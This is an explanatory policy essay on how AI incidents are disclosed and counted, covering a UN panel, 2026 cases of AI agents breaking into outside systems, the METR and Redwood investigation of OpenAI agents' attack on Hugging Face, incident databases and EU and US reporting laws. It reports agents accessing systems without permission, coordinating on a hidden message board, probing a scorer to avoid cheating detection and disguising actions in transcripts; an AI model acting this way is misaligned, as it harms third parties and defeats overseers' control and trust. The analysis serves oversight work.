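McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, writes that the panel's claims to independence need more evidence. He mainly argues that the panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, yet promotes its spread in poorer countries, which depends heavily on investment and expertise from the same companies. He sees this as a continuation of UN policy since 2019, which has been based on the assumption that the global adoption of AI is inevitable and necessary. He adds that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is partly a political choice, even if the panel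 calls its mandate strictly scientific.

McNeil has a point about the choice of subjects. But the panel also warns of the danger he describes, that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It notes that a country which runs an open model can keep sensitive data at home and need not fear that the developer will withdraw access. His criticism shows that the panel's judgements are open to dispute, but not that a company or a UN official influenced them.

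A few passages in the preliminary report make it harder to claim that the panel is distant from the UN. The panel assumes that the UN is the main global forum on risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option" and writes that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. These may well be the members' sincere views, but an outside reader could fairly wonder whether a panel with a UN secretariat and nine UN rapporteurs would have found it easy to write the opposite.

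Some members' jobs raise a more familiar conflict of interest. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese for Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft. They understand how companies build and deploy AI, and a panel without such people might make elementary mistakes, but they are also helping to assess an industry that pays them. The resolution allows no more than two members with the same affiliation, which prevents any one company from dominating. The list at the front of the report gives each member's country but not their employer, and adding employers would be an easy improvement.

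These members do not solve the panel's lack of access to data, because employees normally owe their companies confidentiality. A member from a developer cannot simply tell the other 39 what the company's incident logs contain. The panel has to manage the conflict of interest without getting the information that might have justified accepting it.

The rules for reaching agreement are also unsettled. Under the panel's "broad consensus", no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not specify how many objections would block a finding or how a dissenting member can record a disagreement. This could matter if, for example, most members wanted to report that a company's safeguards had failed and a few, including one who works for the company, disagreed. Rules on voting, dissent and recusal would be much easier to agree on before such a case arises.

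The panel's members weighed published studies, many by independent researchers, but did not rerun the tests or inspect any company's records. Gill's description of the realities in the preliminary report as "independently verified", made in a United Nations press release, therefore overstates what they did. Some of the evidence also came from a member's own work. Anna Korhonen, who sits on the panel, co-wrote the paper behind the estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI.

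The panel also relies on the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill. The two reports' agreement on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

### The 2027 report

The UN panel says its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That is about ten months after the first report, which should leave more time for outside review. The members also intend to update the preliminary report during the year. Further briefs may cover subjects such as child safety, the environment, financial markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

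Governments may influence what the panel studies, since it has offered to take on new tasks from member states and to consider the outcomes of the Global Dialogue. That need not compromise its findings. Governments also help choose the IPCC's questions, and if they asked the panel for a fixed set of safety indicators, its reports could be much easier to compare from year to year.

The timing could lead to some duplication. If a third International AI Safety Report appears for the Geneva summit in June 2027, governments will receive two broad assessments within about two months, with Bengio in a leading role on both. The teams could divide the subjects between them, as they have begun to do, and agree on common definitions, starting with loss of control.

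## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems without permission. The public learned of one break-in within days and of others only after three to five months. These delays limit how current a yearly account of AI incidents can be.

Most of the known cases happened while developers were training or testing models, so there were no customers to notice them. The table lists the cases in roughly chronological order and shows the number of days from each event to its first public disclosure, with a range where only the month or part of the month is certain.

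| Event | When it happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Who disclosed it | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 |
| OpenAI agents using strangers' Hugging Face accounts | 13 and 26 May | Partly, in late May | – | 26 August | OpenAI | 105 and 92 |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | – | – | About 19 September | Google | 111–141 |
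| Anthropic's model filing visa applications | May and August | – | – | October | Anthropic | About 150 for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister | 96–103 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed it unaided; told of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5; 10 for OpenAI's role |
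| OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the public | – | 4 September | Outside researchers | – |
| OpenAI agent and the New South Wales government | About the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI | Under 14 |

Five of the seven measurable lags lasted at least three months. OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about its three best-known cases: the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the wiki posts.

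The wiki case came to light because the site happened to keep a public edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used the edit history to rebuild deleted pages. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known for weeks. The company acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. Outsiders could not have reconstructed the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents this way, because those organizations' server logs are private.

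### Two halves of one incident

Hugging Face discovered the July attack without OpenAI's help. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

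On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers and OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing, so a register that received a separate report from each company might have counted two incidents.

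Some basic facts about the attack took time to establish. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed its exact date, so a register compiled that day could not have included a lag measured from it. Both companies also revised their accounts after publishing them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such corrections if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew at the time.

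OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, about six and a half weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an improvised message board that let agents meant to work separately communicate. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought down an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and repaired the service. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the message board was, and tests resumed on 7 July.

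An outside register of near misses would probably not have received these warnings either. OpenAI could have reported the May episode only if the people who saw it had recognised its importance and passed the information on. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also leaves open whose awareness counts.

### Where three months went

The Medicare breach has the most detailed public timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

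The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. A register should use one time zone throughout, since using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the notification adds a day to the lag between them.

The lag has three parts, all in Australian time:

up to 54 days to find the breach + at least 29 days to tell the agency + 13 to 20 days to tell the public = 96 to 103 days

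The first two figures are bounds because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have known of it earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, its security team reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the breach. A duty to notify victims promptly would have shortened the second part but not the first. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people even with partial information.

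Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, and the agency's cybersecurity staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated the incident low in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Victims can also have reasons to delay publicity, so a reporting system that relies on them alone will miss cases.

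It will also miss cases that victims never detect. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, caught its intruders within days.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

The two events disclosed fastest are also among the most recent in the table. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is probably a real improvement, but the table can't establish it, because any autumn break-ins that are slow to be disclosed aren't in it yet. At the end of November, a break-in from early October can appear only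 if somebody disclosed it within two months, while one from early May could have taken nearly seven months to be disclosed.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later it added four accounts on four other services, plus a few more from other tests. By 6 October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review some 50 petabytes of data, from tests going back to November 2025. The growth in the count is therefore weak evidence that agents became more dangerous over those eleven weeks.

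Developers' incident findings are also hard to compare without knowing how much activity each developer searched, and how. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case. Without those details about both searches, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's agents behaved better.

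### What a June cutoff would have missed

The *International AI Safety Report* came out two months after its evidence cutoff. A yearly report on the same schedule with a cutoff of 30 June 2026 would have missed at least five cases in the table that had already begun: the Anthropic case at three organisations, the use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts, the Gemini case, the first visa applications and the Medicare breach.

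The yearly report could still have covered other events, such as the dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies that METR documented in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, as The Decoder notes. But when it appeared at the end of August, it could not have mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, which readers would have known about for weeks. Three of the five earlier cases would still have been secret.

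| Last day for new evidence | How many of the five cases were public |
|---|---|
| 30 June | 0 |
| 31 July | 1 |
| 31 August | 2 |
| 30 September | 4 |
| 31 October | 5 |

One remedy is to set separate cutoffs for events and for evidence. A report on incidents up to 30 June, with evidence accepted until 31 October, could have included all five, but it would have been delayed by four months. Its figures would still need revising a year later, because other incidents from the same period may yet come to light.

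Asking developers for confidential data would not reveal incidents they had not yet found themselves. OpenAI seems to have found the Medicare breach only in the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, so even a complete and honest submission on 30 June would probably have left it out. The editors would have to ask developers to search their old logs before each submission, and ask again the following year.

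### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

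OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a broader one. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To test their coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

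Hugging Face did its own reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The three accounts measure different things:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | About 17,600 recovered actions |
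| Main period | 8–13 July | 7–13 July | 9–13 July |
| Agents' aim | To find solutions and satisfy the automated scorer | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To steal the test solutions |

The counts don't contradict one another, but a register that took the attack's size from whichever account came first could record it as 41, 1,200 or 17,600. METR also reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which gives a rough denominator. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack.

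OpenAI and METR agree that an unreleased research model did most of the work, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. They also agree that unsolvable tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had solved.

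The difference over motive matters for prevention, because if the agents wanted the answers, storing them more securely might stop a repeat. But METR found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, which they feared would reject them for cheating. METR's account is probably more reliable on this point, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the aim from their actions. OpenAI adds that its scorer did not make the check the agents feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

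### What nobody outside could check

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, though it examined almost nothing from before 7 July. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, gives only 7 to 13 July in a post with the same title. Both periods exclude the agents' behaviour in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the dates of the missed warnings. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but OpenAI's side had hired it.

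The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised in the record, although every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board significantly but cannot rule it out.

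Three people could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. Nothing suggests that the model tried to protect itself, but METR reports that the analysis agents made errors that its staff missed for some time, and it expects that other errors remain.

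OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Air accident investigators have less reason for that fear, because the Chicago Convention requires an investigation whether or not the airline wants one.

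## The OECD's incident monitor and voluntary company reports

The OECD automatically compiles a public register of AI incidents from news reports, and since 2025 it has also published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. Both cover many countries, but the register misses incidents that journalists haven't reported, and companies decide what to include in their answers.

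### From news article to database entry

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to process about 1,000 news events a day. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the software does this. Nobody investigates any of these events the way METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

The articles come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into "events" when they cover the same occurrence. The OECD takes only events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger model then uses Event Registry's summary of each remaining event to classify the event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

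Next, the models classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles in prominent outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

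The process runs every day on events that are one to four days old. That is much faster than ICAO's yearly safety report, but an event's age is counted from when it appears in the news, not from when the failure happened.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. In practice, the hazard category is very broad. Of 17 entries dated 12 November 2026, nine were incidents and eight were hazards. The hazards included a $30 million funding round for a maker of military drone software, a new Israeli cruise missile and a speech by a US Federal Reserve governor about jobs. Nothing had gone wrong in any of these three cases, so an aviation regulator would not class them as near misses.

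The incidents vary just as much. In one entry, North Korean hackers used deepfake videos to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. In another, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. A lawsuit against five AI companies is also listed as an incident because the complaint cited earlier cyberattacks.

### Nineteen thousand entries

The monitor had about 19,011 incidents and hazards on 13 November 2026. In mid-September the OECD had listed about 17,048, so the total grew by roughly 34 a day:

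(19,011 − 17,048) ÷ 57 days ≈ 34 per day

The OECD's methodology page gives an average of 30 a day in one place and about 10 in another. Some of the growth may also come from old events, because the OECD has been reclassifying records from before November 2024, when it switched to language models.

The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share can fall even as incidents increase, so its decline doesn't show that AI is becoming safer. For example, using invented figures, if incidents rose from 20 to 30 a day while all AI news events rose from 500 to 1,000, the share would fall from 4% to 3%. Newspapers may just be writing more about other AI topics, such as AI companies' share prices. A rate per session or per hour of use would be much more informative, but news articles don't contain the data needed to calculate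 one.

The same caution applies to trends in particular kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that the share of coverage is growing for some themes, shrinking for others, and rising and falling for others still. A theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises.

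The monitor also lists some events more than once. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. On 10 November the OECD listed the creation of an Australian AI regulator as an incident, because the articles mentioned the OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. If the first reports of the breach, in September, also produced an entry, the monitor has counted it at least twice. Two of the entries for 12 November concern the use of smart glasses to cheat in the same South Korean accountancy exam.

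### A common form for incidents

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out a form that anyone recording an AI incident could use. Its 29 criteria cover the event, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the AI system's data, model and task. Countries can adapt the form to their own laws and are not required to use it.

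The monitor already fills in some of these fields from news articles, such as the country, the industry and the kind of harm. Journalists usually know much less about the model involved or the data that went into it. For the summer's break-ins, only the developers could have completed that part of the form. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would add cases that the press had missed and facts that a court or regulator had checked.

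Even if everyone used the same form, they might fill it in differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently scored ten incidents for the severity of ten types of harm. Their agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are too few to establish the figure precisely, but it suggests that a yearly count of "severe" AI incidents could depend a good deal on who rated them.

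MIT also compared language models' severity ratings with labels that the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. Several models agreed with those labels at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other, though the reviewers' agreement was low. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, the most consistent gave the same classification 94% of the time on average and the least consistent 69%. The OECD's monitor also relies on language models for its severity ratings, but its methodology page reports no comparable test.

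### A database with human editors

The AI Incident Database is much smaller than the OECD's monitor and depends more on people. Sean McGregor, a computer scientist, began work on it in 2018 to help AI companies learn from past failures, as airlines do. Anyone can submit a report, human editors review it, and people and software classify it. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to his slides for a US government workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The number of incidents is lower because several reports can cover the same incident.

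Atherton records that the editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July. That is 365 incidents in nine months, or 1.3 a day, and the OECD's monitor is growing about 25 times as fast. A government that treated a database's growth rate as the number of AI incidents in the world would therefore get a very different answer depending on which database it used.

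Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) against reading the increase from 109 to 148 new incidents as a sharp deterioration. Reports of fake videos during Kosovo's election led him to search the country's media for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents are from Kosovo. Voters there may have seen no more fake videos than voters in neighbouring countries, whose newspapers he had searched less thoroughly.

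Some of the new entries also covered incidents that were several years old. One concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. Several notable cases involving AI agents in late July 2026 missed the cutoff for that batch. Sorting incidents by the date they happened would solve this problem, but the totals for past years would keep rising as editors add old cases. Our World in Data's chart of the database's yearly totals, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, warns about these revisions and about likely undercounting.

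The database is also short of money. In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor describes rising hosting costs and invites companies that sell compliance services to become sponsors in return for direct input into the database's development. These companies have more customers when people worry about AI incidents, so anyone using the database for a pooled report would want to know what their input covered.

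### What reaches the newspapers

An AI failure appears in either database only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to AI, a journalist considers it worth a story, and the OECD's news service or an editor of the other database finds the article. A bank customer who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was artificial. Even if she does, the databases can miss the case if only a local paper in a less widely spoken language reports it.

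The two databases cover failures inside laboratories especially poorly, because outsiders rarely witness them. Neither could have recorded most of the 2026 break-ins until someone disclosed them months later.

Developers rarely report such failures themselves. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that courts can force a company to hand over a candid account of what went wrong and why, which a claimant's lawyer could then use against it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a network of databases to share their incidents, but he acknowledges that after eight years this has not happened.

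He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might well make products safer, but it would give outsiders no data. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies and officials have decades of practice in sharing software vulnerabilities. That seems a realistic start for a pooled report too. A report that began there would cover agents that break into other companies' systems, but not a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager.

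### Estimating the missing cases

Statisticians have a way to estimate how many events two incomplete lists have both missed. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database has 60 events from a certain year, another has 45, and 15 events are in both. The first database therefore has 15 of the second one's 45, or a third. If it also has a third of all the events that happened, the total is three times 60:

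60 × 45 ÷ 15 = 180

Together the databases contain 90 different events (60 + 45 − 15), so by this estimate another 90 are in neither.

The calculation works only if an event on one list is no more likely than any other event to be on the second. Two databases that get their cases from the press fail this condition, so the calculation can at best estimate how many events the press covered. For example, if newspapers covered 180 events and the two databases independently picked up a third and a quarter of them, the lists would have 60 and 45 events, with 15 in common, and the estimate would be 180. If developers had kept another 420 failures to themselves, the true total would be 600, but the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 180.

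The estimate will probably be too low even for that, because a story that runs worldwide is likely to be in both databases, while one from a small local paper may well be in neither. The big stories increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. In the extreme case, every event in the second database is also in the first, and the formula gives 60 × 45 ÷ 45 = 60, as if nothing were missing. This would happen in a comparison of the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker, because the tracker takes all its incidents from the database.

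Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. Databases often describe the same event under different titles, and if the analysts matched only 10 of the 15 shared events, they would get an estimate of 270 events instead of 180. Differences in definition have the same effect. The OECD's entry about a cruise missile has no counterpart in a database that includes only actual harms, so it would look like an event the other database had missed.

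Developers' own logs would add many events that the press never covered, but they would make a poor second list for this formula. Most of these events would be failures during tests, which journalists seldom hear about, so the logs would overlap very little with a press database and the estimate would be far too high. The editors of a pooled report would do better to estimate test failures and public harms separately.

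### What companies say about themselves

The OECD also collects information from companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Through the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025, the OECD asks organisations how they carry out the code's 11 actions. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the original questionnaire covered areas such as risk identification, information security, governance and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages organisations to update them every year.

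The OECD's first analysis drew on reports from 20 organisations. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports by about 44 organisations, with 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google have reported in both years. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported. The French developer Mistral has never reported either, although according to the OECD (2026) it was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to complete the new version of the questionnaire.

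Many of the others are far from the frontier of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. A school's answers about how it manages its AI systems may be useful, but they aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The new version partly solves this by having separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. It also adds questions about AI agents.

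Readers can use these reports to check whether two developers both claim to use outside testers, or whether a company describes a process for handling incidents. This can be particularly useful if one company leaves out something its rivals all describe. For 16 organisations, readers can also compare this year's answers with last year's, though the new questionnaire makes it harder to tell whether a company changed its practices or only answered a different question.

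The answers do not show how well any of this works. Two developers could both write that they investigate every serious incident promptly, even if one had three incidents and took two days over each, while the other had 300 and took two months. The OECD does not review or verify the reports before it publishes them. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information, which would normally include the incident logs that a pooled report needs most.

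A pooled report could still use the framework as a starting point. Several leading developers already answer the OECD's questions each year, so the OECD could also ask them for a few numbers, such as how many unauthorised actions they found and how many hours their agents ran. It would have no power to make developers answer or to check their answers.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* whether or not they volunteer. The December 2025 edition therefore covers Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, none of which is on the OECD's list.

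The institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used published documents and test results, and sent the companies a survey. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
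| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that might match or surpass humans.

An official can read this table in seconds, far faster than 60 questionnaires. But a single grade combines very different things, so a company with excellent disclosure and poor risk assessment could get the same average as one that was mediocre at both. The experts also have to judge mostly from what companies publish, so a developer that does good work in private will score badly. Google DeepMind complained that the July 2025 edition did not reflect all its safety efforts. A developer can also lose marks only for failures that are known at the time of grading, so none of the break-ins of 2026 could affect the December 2025 grades.

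The institute also has strong views on the subject, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It uses outside experts as graders, which helps, but it still chose the six areas they grade, including existential risk. A critic who considers that risk speculative would be unlikely to have included it. Because the institute publishes the evidence behind each indicator, such a critic can leave that area out and recalculate the average.

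Comparing grades over time is harder. DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a D between July and December 2025, but the index also went from 33 indicators to 35, so the company may have improved, or the new indicators may have raised its grade.

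## Incident reporting laws in the European Union and US states

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. California has done so since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will add similar requirements on 1 January 2027. Developers risk a fine if they ignore these laws, whereas the OECD's questionnaire is voluntary. But the American laws apply to very few events short of a catastrophe, and none of the four authorities has to publish the reports it receives.

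### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents, which the European Commission (2025) distinguishes in draft guidance. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must report to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

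The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Model developers must report such incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days.

The safety and security part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the Code. Under Commitment 9, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

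According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers must follow the first report with an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and what they did in response. If a developer discovered a cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolved it on 10 May, its first report would be due by 6 March and its final one by 9 July. A pooled report with a cutoff of 30 June might therefore have to use an unfinished account of the incident.

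The developer must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving its models, and give customers and outsiders a way to report such incidents. This could reveal cases that the developer's own monitoring missed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Meta still has to report serious incidents, but without the Code's fixed deadlines. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now demand information or access to a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

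### California's definition

California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
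2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down hospitals but directed the attack itself, the attack would apparently fall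 outside this definition, regardless of how much damage it did.

The third kind of incident is harder to interpret because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report define the term differently from each other, and two developers could easily do the same.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form needs to cover only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to include the model's name or how much the developer had used it, so a pooled report couldn't calculate a rate from these answers.

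Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only these developers face a penalty for failing to report an incident, up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its old logs after the Hugging Face attack, so the maximum penalty equals about two days of that spending.

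### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word but set a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Without the second condition, a developer could postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

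Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the 72-hour reporting deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The deadline stayed in the law, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines.

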